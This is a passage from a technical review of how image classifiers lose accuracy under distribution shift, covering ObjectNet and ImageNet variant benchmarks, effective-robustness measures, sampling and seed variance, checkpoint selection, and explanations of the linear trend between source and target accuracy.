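Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 shared classes. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap did not noticeably narrow. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 29% on ObjectNet.

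Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the three things they randomized. For each class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all classes. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room and viewpoint and 20 for rotation. In the best settings, it mostly returned to its ImageNet level.

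This analysis exaggerates the effects, because some settings will rank best or worst by chance even if all are equally easy. Each shared class has about 41 photographs per room. At an accuracy near 29%, the best and worst of four equally easy rooms would differ by more than ten points by chance alone. Most of the 15-point difference for background could therefore be noise, and the analysis is a poor guide to how much each factor contributes. A fairer version would identify the best settings on half the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half.

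The ObjectNet team's fine-tuning experiment, a one-time exception to their own ban on training with the dataset, is better evidence that the difficulty is more than an unfamiliar style of photograph. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight ObjectNet images for each shared class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64, about half the data. If the problem were common to all the photographs, such as phone cameras or indoor lighting, a few examples should have fixed more of it. But the last layer can only reweight the features that the network already extracts, so fine-tuning the whole network might have recovered more.

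Seven people who named the objects in ObjectNet scenes were right about 95% of the time, so most photographs are recognizable. However, they could list several objects per scene, while a classifier's top-1 answer has to match the one labelled object.

### Object size and position

Because workers photographed real rooms, many ObjectNet images show objects besides the labelled one. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argues that the original test therefore measured both finding the object and recognizing it. To separate the two, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. Borji measured accuracy 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the full images. For bananas, which often take up little of the picture, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

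Accuracy on boxes was only 10 to 15 points higher than the full-image scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. The same box accuracy was a larger improvement over Borji's own full-image scores, which were lower than the published ones, possibly because Borji didn't average predictions over altered copies of each image. Measured from the published scores, roughly 25 to 35 points of the original 40 to 45 point drop remain. Borji allows that the original code might gain as much as 30 points from boxes, but even then at least 15 points would remain.

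A fair comparison would also crop the ImageNet photographs. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, cropping to the largest object lowered ImageNet accuracy by 9 to 11 points, so the gap between cropped ObjectNet and cropped ImageNet may be smaller than 25 to 35 points. But in practice, photographs rarely come with a box around the right object. For a team that will run its model on whole photographs, the full drop is the relevant number, and the cropped results help explain it.

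While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, hands covering objects, dim lighting and objects that people could identify only after careful inspection. There is no count of these, so their contribution to the gap can't be subtracted. Some ObjectNet classes are also easy to confuse, such as "envelope" and "letter" or "bath towel" and "dishrag".

Taesiri and colleagues studied framing more systematically, on all four test sets. They resized each image to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions per scale, giving 324 views. Some views zoomed in on part of the image, and others shrank the whole image. They then checked whether a classifier got at least one view right. The 36 most useful views gave nearly as good results as all 324. The table shows accuracy on the standard view and the share of images classified correctly in at least one of the 36 views. The ImageNet column covers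 all 1,000 classes, so subtracting the other columns from it doesn't give a fair comparison.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, any of 36 views | ObjectNet | ObjectNet, any of 36 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 31.4% | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 46.7% | 28.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 55.7% | 36.2% | 69.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 68.4% | 30.9% | 70.3% |
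| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 66.3% | 89.6% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18.0% | 0.9% | 31.9% |

The columns for 36 views give upper limits that no one could reach in use, because picking the right view requires knowing the answer. Random guessing also benefits from 36 attempts, but the ResNet-50 does far better than chance on ImageNet-A, so it can recognize many of these objects in a suitable view. About 44% of ImageNet-A images and 30% of ObjectNet images are misclassified in all 36 views, so framing alone does not explain those errors.

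In a simpler test that doesn't require knowing the answer, Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A image and kept only its centre. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from about 0.1% to 14.6%, and ViT-B/32 reached 24.7%. Any change to the model or the crop should raise accuracy somewhat, because the filter removed only photographs that particular ResNet-50s got right in particular crops. But retraining the ResNet-50, which also changes its errors, had raised its accuracy to only 2.17%, so most of the gain must come from the framing. Taesiri and colleagues credit *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) with the earlier finding that cropping to the main object can raise accuracy on ImageNet-A.

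Zooming in on the centre works because that is where the objects usually are. Taesiri and colleagues compared the nine positions separately, again counting an image as correct if the model classified it correctly at any scale. Accuracy at the centre was higher than at the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 points on ObjectNet, but by only one to five points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet by learning to give more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting better at unusual poses or confusing scenes. If a team's own images have small, centred objects, a tighter crop might raise accuracy more than a different checkpoint would.

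### Scores of later models

In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP with the large ViT-L/14 image encoder scored 71.3% on ImageNet-A and 66.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 0.2% and 36.2% for the ResNet-50. CLIP's source accuracy was slightly lower than the ResNet-50's, so source validation would have ranked the ResNet-50 just ahead. Zooming in on the centre helped every ImageNet-trained model but did not help CLIP.

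Huang and colleagues report 47.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. TPS, the best of the test-time methods they compared, raised this to 58.4%. Another method, ZERO, leaves the weights unchanged and takes a majority vote among the model's confident predictions on altered copies of each image. ZERO gained 8.2 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.7 on ImageNet-R and 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, which suggests that errors on ImageNet-A depend unusually often on the exact view. Both CLIP models date from 2021, so the larger model's scores of 71.3% and 66.3% are best read as a minimum for strong models of 2025 and 2026.

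A model that does well on photographs may do poorly on drawings. Taesiri and colleagues also tested three ResNet-50s that differ only in their data augmentation. One had standard training, one used DeepAugment and AugMix, and one used CutMix with MoEx, which exchanges statistics between the internal features of two training images.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
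|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 3.9% | 34.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| MoEx and CutMix | 79.0% | 8.0% | 38.6% | 35.5% | 24.0% |

Source validation selects the model trained with MoEx and CutMix. Of the three models, it is the most accurate on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but the least accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it scores about 11 and 9 points below the model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

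## Computing the gap and its margin of error

The gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, but it can be misleading when the two accuracies cover different sets of classes. Wortsman and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP with a large image encoder (ViT-L/14@336px) scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a gap of −12.7 points. This doesn't show that CLIP recognizes paintings and toys better than photographs, because ImageNet-R is easier in one respect. It has only 200 fairly distinct classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

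### Matching the classes

A fair comparison uses the same classes for the source and target scores. To compute the source score for ImageNet-R, the team keeps only the 10,000 ImageNet validation images from the 200 ImageNet-R classes. It also lets the model choose only among those classes, ignoring its scores for the other 800. Without this second restriction, the model could still lose points on the validation images by picking one of the 800 classes, a mistake it can't make on ImageNet-R.

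Measuring source accuracy on only the target's classes can change the gap substantially. A standard ResNet-50 scores about 76% on all of ImageNet, 92.1% on ImageNet photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. Its gap is therefore 56 points, but using its accuracy on all of ImageNet would give 40. If matching the classes raised CLIP's source accuracy by as much as the ResNet-50's, CLIP's source accuracy would be about 92% and its gap about 3 points. This is a rough guess, because the two models may confuse different classes.

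Taori and colleagues match classes in this way for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so its scores need no correction.

### Four measures

Once the classes match, there are several ways to compare source and target accuracy:

- The gap is acc_source − acc_target.
- The accuracy ratio is acc_target / acc_source, the target accuracy as a share of the source accuracy.
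- Effective robustness is ρ(f) = acc_target(f) − β(acc_source(f)). Here β(x) is the baseline, the target accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with source accuracy x.
- Relative robustness is τ(f′) = acc_target(f′) − acc_target(f), where f′ is a version of model f that someone has changed to make it more robust.

Taori and colleagues, who introduced effective and relative robustness, use two hypothetical models to show why target accuracy alone is not enough to judge robustness. Model A has a source accuracy of 80% and a target accuracy of 75%, while model B has 90% and 76%. B scores one point higher on the target images, but it loses 14 points between the two tests and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. B's higher target accuracy may come from being a better classifier in general.

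Effective robustness needs a formula for β. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, published one for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which they fitted to the scores of many ImageNet models. For a model with a source accuracy of 76%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Convert the accuracy to log-odds: ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.153.
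2. Apply the fitted line, with slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896: 0.9225 × 1.153 − 0.4896 = 0.574.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: 1 / (1 + e^−0.574) = 0.640.

An ordinary model at 76% on ImageNet should therefore score about 64.0% on ImageNetV2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scored 66% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of +2 points. If ImageNetV2 were the target set for models A and B, the formula would predict 68.8% for A and 82.3% for B.

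| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Target accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Gap | 5 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Effective robustness | +6.2 points | −6.3 points |

Model A beats B on every measure except target accuracy, but a team that has to classify the target images should still deploy B, because B gets more of them right. If A had been made by changing B to make it more robust, the change would have raised effective robustness by 12.5 points, but its relative robustness would be −1 point. Taori and colleagues found real cases like this among adversarially trained models. On a test built from video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore expect a useful method to have both positive effective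 robustness and positive relative robustness.

The relevant quantity for choosing a checkpoint is the difference in target accuracy, since that is what selection regret measures. Effective robustness can move in the opposite direction from target accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, its accuracy rose on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness by the formula above fell from 5.5 points to 0.9. If two checkpoints have the same source accuracy, the one with the higher target accuracy also has the smaller gap, the higher ratio and the higher effective robustness.

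Effective robustness also depends on the target set. Taori and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and about −0.1 on ImageNetV2.

### The logit and probit scales

The log-odds, or logit, of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at 50%, 1.15 at 76% and 2.20 at 90%. The same gain in accuracy is larger on this scale near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, adds 0.75. A straight line on the logit scale never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

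The probit scale works much like the logit scale but uses the normal distribution. The probit of x is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left, so the probit of 76% is 0.71 and that of 90% is 1.28. Andreassen and colleagues compared the scales by R², the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by the line. On ImageNet they got 0.984 with raw accuracies, 0.995 with probits and 0.996 with logits. The choice between logit and probit hardly matters, and even raw accuracies fit well. The transformation helps most with very weak and very strong models.

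On the raw scale the fitted line becomes a curve, so the gap and the accuracy ratio change with source accuracy even for a model exactly on the baseline. Such a model has a gap of 12.0 points at a source accuracy of 50%, about 13 points in the low sixties and 7.7 points at 90%. Its accuracy ratio rises from 0.76 at 50% to 0.91 at 90%, while its effective robustness stays at zero. If the gap shrinks or the ratio rises as a team's models improve, this may therefore be only the normal effect of higher source accuracy.

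The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and reported the accuracy ratio as "effective robustness". Among the models trained to copy another model's attention maps, those that trained longer had higher ratios (correlation 0.978) but lower effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it. Ponnock reports both results and avoids the conflict by basing the main comparisons on checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy.

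### The choice of reference models

The baseline depends on which models the researchers fitted it to. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet-1k and without any method for improving robustness. These models don't all fall exactly on the line. On ImageNetV2, the ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.8 points below it, a wider ResNet-101 is 0.9 below and an SE-ResNeXt-101 is 0.5 above. An effective robustness of half a point on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that a method helped.

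Models trained on other data are harder to compare, because which ones look more robust can depend on the source test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ImageNetV2 as the target, using one group of models trained on ImageNet and another trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. With ImageNet as the source test, the YFCC models mostly had higher target accuracy for a given source accuracy, so they looked more robust. The ImageNet models looked more robust when the source test was held-out YFCC images instead. Each group does relatively badly on a source test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected target accuracy and makes its actual target accuracy look high by comparison.

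Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict target accuracy from both source tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two source tests, w_x, w_y and b are fitted numbers, and expit turns log-odds back into an accuracy. The fit covered 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million images from LAION (a large public collection of captioned web images) or on mixtures of the two. Using both accuracies instead of ImageNet accuracy alone raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982 for ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 for ImageNet-Sketch. The average effective robustness of the LAION models over four target sets fell from 5.96 points to zero.

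Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models aren't more robust than ordinary classifiers, but some larger LAION models, which they downloaded and did not use in the fit, still scored 7.5 points above expectation on ImageNet-R. This was far less than the 39.8 points under the single-test baseline. The second source test also probably removes part of what a user cares about from the measure. It consists of LAION images, which presumably include drawings and paintings, so a model that is good at drawings will tend to score well on it, which raises the model's expected target accuracy. Such a model can have an effective robustness of zero and still be good at sketches.

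The method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP because its training data is private. These problems don't arise for checkpoints from a single run on ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues do not intend their method to replace the usual baseline when all models share one training set. But fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet changes the model's effective training data during the run. For CLIP models that Shi and colleagues pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet, average effective robustness was −1.3 points with one source test and +2.0 with two, so its sign depended on the baseline.

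### Pretraining data that already covers the target

ImageNet-Sketch tests a new kind of picture only if the model hasn't trained on sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet's training set also contains near duplicates of 2.67% of its validation images. A model with 76% accuracy could gain at most about 0.6 points of source accuracy by getting all of these right.

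Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on close matches. They measured how similar two images are by comparing the numbers that a CLIP image encoder produces for each. For every sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted any LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They did the same for the other test sets and trained a CLIP model from scratch each time.

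After separate rounds of deletions, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same source accuracy, about 68%, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the close matches account for about 5 points of the 36-point advantage on that dataset. The deletions changed accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by less than half a point.

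But deleting the closest matches leaves many other drawings. If the test set has a sketch of a dog, the procedure may remove similar sketches of dogs and keep sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by several of the same researchers, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions. It set the thresholds strictly, so that about 98% of the images labelled as renditions were renditions, which gives a lower limit on the number of renditions in each training set.

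| Training set | Images | Renditions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.4% |
| LAION, duplicates removed | 200 million | 7.9% |
| LAION, duplicates and close matches to six test sets removed | 187 million | 6.4% |

The set with the close matches removed still had at least 12 million renditions, compared with about 5,000 in ImageNet. The researchers then built a training set of 57 million natural images from LAION. CLIP models trained on it did markedly worse on renditions, and the researchers conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from training on renditions. This test may still slightly overstate CLIP's robustness, because the filter for natural images was right about 95% of the time on held-out examples, so a few million of the 57 million images may not be natural.

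The same paper reports that at least 5% of ImageNet-R consists of natural images. If a ResNet-50 classifies 92% of those images correctly, its overall score of 36.1% corresponds to about 33% on the true renditions, which makes its gap on the renditions 3 points larger than the published one.

For CLIP, the gap between photographs and sketches compares two kinds of pictures that are both in its training data. The gap is still useful to a team whose sketches resemble those on the web, because CLIP's high accuracy should carry over to its sketches. It is much weaker evidence about CLIP's accuracy on pictures that are rare online, such as images from a new medical scanner.

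### Sampling error

A test set is a finite sample, so a model's score on it differs somewhat from its accuracy on all images of that kind. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) in each direction. For a given n, the interval is widest when p is 50%.

| Test set | Images | 95% half-width at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 1.1 points |
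| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1.0 points |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.6 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet validation | about 50,000 | 0.4 points |

Class matching can shrink a test set a lot. Only 15 of the 100 classes in Ponnock's experiments appear in ImageNet-A. At the average class size, those 15 classes contain about 560 images, which increases the half-width of the confidence interval to about 4 points.

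The formula fails at very low accuracies. A model with no correct answers on ImageNet-A would get a half-width of zero, as if we were certain that its true accuracy was zero. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by using Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. For zero correct answers out of 7,500, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 0.05%.

The gap has sampling error from both tests. Because the source and target images are different, the gap's margin of error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two half-widths. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, the half-widths are about 0.53 points for the 10,000 photographs and 0.54 for the renditions, so the gap is 56.0 ± 0.8 points. Sampling error does not explain a drop that large, but it matters for differences of a point or less, which are common between neighbouring checkpoints.

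These intervals treat the images as independent draws, which isn't quite true of ImageNet-Sketch because some classes include flipped and rotated copies. They also don't account for wrong labels or for how the result might differ with other classes.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same images

Comparing two checkpoints image by image uses information that is lost when checking only whether their intervals overlap. Both checkpoints are tested on the same n images, and their results will match on most of them. Only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If b images are right only for the first checkpoint and c only for the second, the difference is (b − c) / n, and its 95% half-width is approximately 1.96 × √(b + c) / n.

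On ImageNet-Sketch, PAR corrected 1,617 of AlexNet's errors and added 1,098 new ones, a net gain of 1.0 points on about 50,850 images. The paired formula gives a half-width of 0.2 points, while treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give 0.4. The benefit of pairing should be greater for two neighbouring checkpoints from an ordinary run, because they usually disagree on fewer images than AlexNet and PAR did.

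Ratios and effective robustness have no equally simple formula, so Ponnock uses a paired bootstrap. This draws a random sample of the test images with replacement, scores every model on that sample and recalculates the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The source images need resampling too, because the calculation also uses source accuracy.

### Variation between training runs

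Pairing accounts for variation from the choice of test images, but not for variation from chance during training. The starting weights, the order of the training images and the random edits to them all depend on a random seed, so a second run with a different seed produces a different model.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured this by training 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds. Their scores on the ImageNet validation set had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, most of it noise from the finite test set. Models get some images right in some runs and wrong in others, and with 50,000 images these differences don't cancel out exactly. Jordan calculated the variance the scores would have if such errors were independent of each other and subtracted it from the observed variance. The remainder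 estimates the variance in the models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Runs that are practically equal on ImageNet can therefore differ noticeably on drawings. On ImageNet-Sketch, two runs with the same settings will differ by more than 0.7 points about one time in twenty, even with unlimited test images. A half-point gain there, based on one run per method, is weak evidence that one method is better. Source accuracy also doesn't help identify the better seeds. Across the 1,000 runs, it explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on any shifted set. The only sizeable correlation was between ImageNet-R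 and ImageNet-Sketch (R² of 0.14), which both contain many sketches.

The seed can affect both when a run stops and how well it performs. Ponnock ended training when source accuracy had not improved by at least 0.1 points over five checks, or 25 epochs. Runs that differed only in their seed stopped as much as 145 epochs apart. If the validation set has ImageNet's usual 50 images per class, it contains 5,000 images, and 0.1 points is five of them. The time at which one run peaks therefore doesn't reliably predict when another will.

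### The highest point of a noisy curve

Peak time and selection regret both depend on finding the maximum of a curve, and the maximum of noisy measurements is biased upward. Suppose a run has 30 checkpoints with the same true target accuracy, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the 30 measurements will on average be about 0.6 points too high, and the curve will appear to peak at a random epoch.

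Jordan demonstrated the effect with seeds instead of checkpoints, using 60,000 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the networks with the luckiest seeds scored above 95%. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average of all the networks by only 0.02 percentage points on the second half. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

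This bias makes selection regret look larger than it is. The best checkpoint's target accuracy is the maximum of a noisy curve, so it is too high. The target accuracy of the checkpoint picked by source validation doesn't have this bias, because source validation uses different images. In the example with 30 equal checkpoints, the true regret is zero, but the measured regret would average about 0.6 points. Averaging over many runs doesn't fix this, because a regret calculated this way can never be negative.

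A simple remedy is to split the target images in half. The researcher finds the best checkpoint on one half, then measures both checkpoints on the other. For ImageNet-R, this leaves 15,000 images to measure on. The measured gap can now be negative. If it is negative about as often as positive over several runs, the apparent peak was probably noise.

Splitting the images removes only the luck that comes from the choice of test images. A checkpoint may be better on sketches than its neighbours because of chance events in that training run, and its advantage will then also appear on the second half of the images. Jordan's figures for ImageNet-Sketch suggest that such real differences are common under distribution shift. That checkpoint is a good one to deploy, but the same epoch may not be better in the next run. Researchers need to repeat the run with several seeds to find out whether target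 accuracy regularly peaks at a certain point in training.

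## The usual link between source and target accuracy, and when their peaks separate

The main reason to trust source validation is that classifiers with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too. The relationship is nearly linear on the logit or probit scale. However, most of the evidence compares finished models whose accuracies differ by many percentage points, while checkpoints near the end of a run may differ by a fraction of a point.

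### Evidence for the linear trend

In a linear fit across Taori and colleagues' 78 standard models, ImageNet accuracy explains almost all the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy (r² rounds to 1.00) and 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R broadly follow the same pattern, but the trend for ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the full set. Training on fewer images lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the line fitted to the standard models.

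*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) extended the evidence to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of data. The table shows some of its fits on the probit scale.

| Source | Target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected by repeating CIFAR-10's procedure | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
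| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |

Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images, fell on the same lines as deep networks. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts that vary continuously in strength, again found that source and target accuracy are correlated. Larger models were more accurate on its shifted images, but in the model family analysed, their higher source accuracy explained the advantage.

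The most relevant result for choosing checkpoints comes from Miller and colleagues, who tested networks after every epoch. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and measured target accuracy on CINIC-10, on the foggy images and on CIFAR-10.2, a second repeat of CIFAR-10's data collection. The checkpoints fell on the same line as the finished models, with an R² of 0.99. Runs of 70 epochs on the satellite images gave a similar result. In these runs, stopping early lowered both source and target accuracy without changing the relationship between them.

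On ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, Miller and colleagues compared only separate models and did not repeat the epoch-by-epoch test. Low-accuracy models lay fairly near the line on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Andreassen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet from random starting weights and found no significant effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at any epoch. This is only weak evidence about the other four sets, because ImageNetV2 is a much milder shift.

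Source and target accuracy can peak at different checkpoints even when R² over the whole run is 0.99. At that R², 1% of the variance in target accuracy lies off the line, so the typical miss is a tenth (√0.01) of the standard deviation in target accuracy. In a run that starts near chance, that standard deviation can easily be 10 points, which makes the typical miss about one point. The last few checkpoints often differ by less than that. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) discusses a similar case among finished models. A probit line through 66 ImageNet models had an R² of 0.998 on ImageNetV2, but the model farthest from the line still missed it by a full point.

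The trend is also an average over all the target images, so it can hide groups of images on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. In a set of chest X-rays, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a group containing about three quarters of the images. With the sketches in PACS as the target, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues did not test the four ImageNet sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the trend appears because common benchmarks lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on misleading cues.

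### Explaining the trend by similar errors

Models don't mathematically have to fall on the line. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on ImageNet and 82% on ImageNetV2, as the fitted line predicts. If it is changed to guess at random on half of all images, its scores fall to about 45% and 41%. The line predicts only 34% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 45% on ImageNet, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of about 7 points. Miller and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that a model can fall off the line, which leaves open why the models people actually train rarely do.

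Mania and Sra explain the link by observing that classifiers tend to get the same images right. They measure this with the dominance probability, the share of source images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, this share would be 14% (0.7 × 0.2). Among the 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs. The more accurate model is therefore right on most of the images that the weaker one gets right, and on others as well.

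The argument is easiest to follow for three models, numbered from least to most accurate, with dominance probabilities of zero on both tests:

1. Every image belongs to one of four groups. Either all three models get it right, only models 2 and 3 do, only model 3 does, or none does.
2. Let p₂₃ be the share of source images that only models 2 and 3 get right, and p₃ the share that only model 3 gets right. Model 2's source accuracy is then p₂₃ higher than model 1's, and model 3's is p₃ higher than model 2's.
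3. On the target images, the same two groups have shares q₂₃ and q₃. Moving from model 1 to model 2 adds p₂₃ to source accuracy and q₂₃ to target accuracy, a slope of q₂₃ / p₂₃. Moving from model 2 to model 3 has a slope of q₃ / p₃.
4. If the shift makes both groups rarer or more common by the same factor, the slopes are equal and the three models lie exactly on a line. If the factors differ only a little, the models lie close to a line.

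The argument therefore also needs the shift to be mild, meaning it changes the sizes of these groups by limited amounts. Mania and Sra checked this for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 using all 274,560 groups that sets of three models define. A group with source share p always had a target share between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008. For models with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and zero dominance, these limits put the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If dominance probabilities can be as high as 5%, this distance can be up to 8.4 points.

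Two invented examples in the paper show why both conditions are necessary. Each has three models with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. In the first, the dominance probabilities are zero but the shift is large, and the target accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. The points are far from a line, but a model with higher source accuracy never does worse on the target. In the second, the shift is as mild as the one to ImageNetV2, but the models make errors independently, and their target accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The second model has higher source accuracy than the first but is seven points worse on the target.

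For choosing checkpoints, the order of the models' accuracies matters more than whether they fall on a straight line. If the later of two checkpoints correctly classifies every target image that the earlier one did, its target accuracy can't be lower. But a low dominance probability on source images doesn't guarantee this on the target, where the kinds of images that the later checkpoint newly gets wrong may be more common.

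The limits are also too loose to help choose between models with similar source accuracy. For three checkpoints with source accuracies of 76.0%, 76.2% and 76.4%, the constants for ImageNetV2 allow the middle one to be about two points off the line. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the theory gives only a poor guarantee because some small groups grew so much, yet the fit is almost perfect. The observed trend is therefore more precise than this theory can explain. Mania and Sra also leave open why models make such similar errors, and they did not measure the four larger ImageNet shifts.

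Andreassen and colleagues tested both conditions on models above the line. They took a network pretrained on JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images, and stopped fine-tuning it on ImageNet when its effective robustness was highest. At that point, its dominance probabilities with standard models were higher than those among standard models, but the mild-shift condition still held. After full fine-tuning, both its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and its unusual dominance probabilities had largely disappeared.

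The early-stopped network also correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every standard model had misclassified, or about 10% of them. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that the same images are easy or hard for all standard models, so better models solve the easy ones plus some harder ones, and that training on other data changes which images are easy or hard. Unusual errors make it possible for a model to deviate from the line, but they don't ensure it. After fine-tuning, CLIP kept high dominance probabilities even though its effective robustness was close to zero.

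### Explaining the trend with a Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume similar errors. In their simplified problem, each image is a point in d-dimensional space and belongs to class +1 or −1. The points in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred at μ for class +1 and at −μ for class −1.

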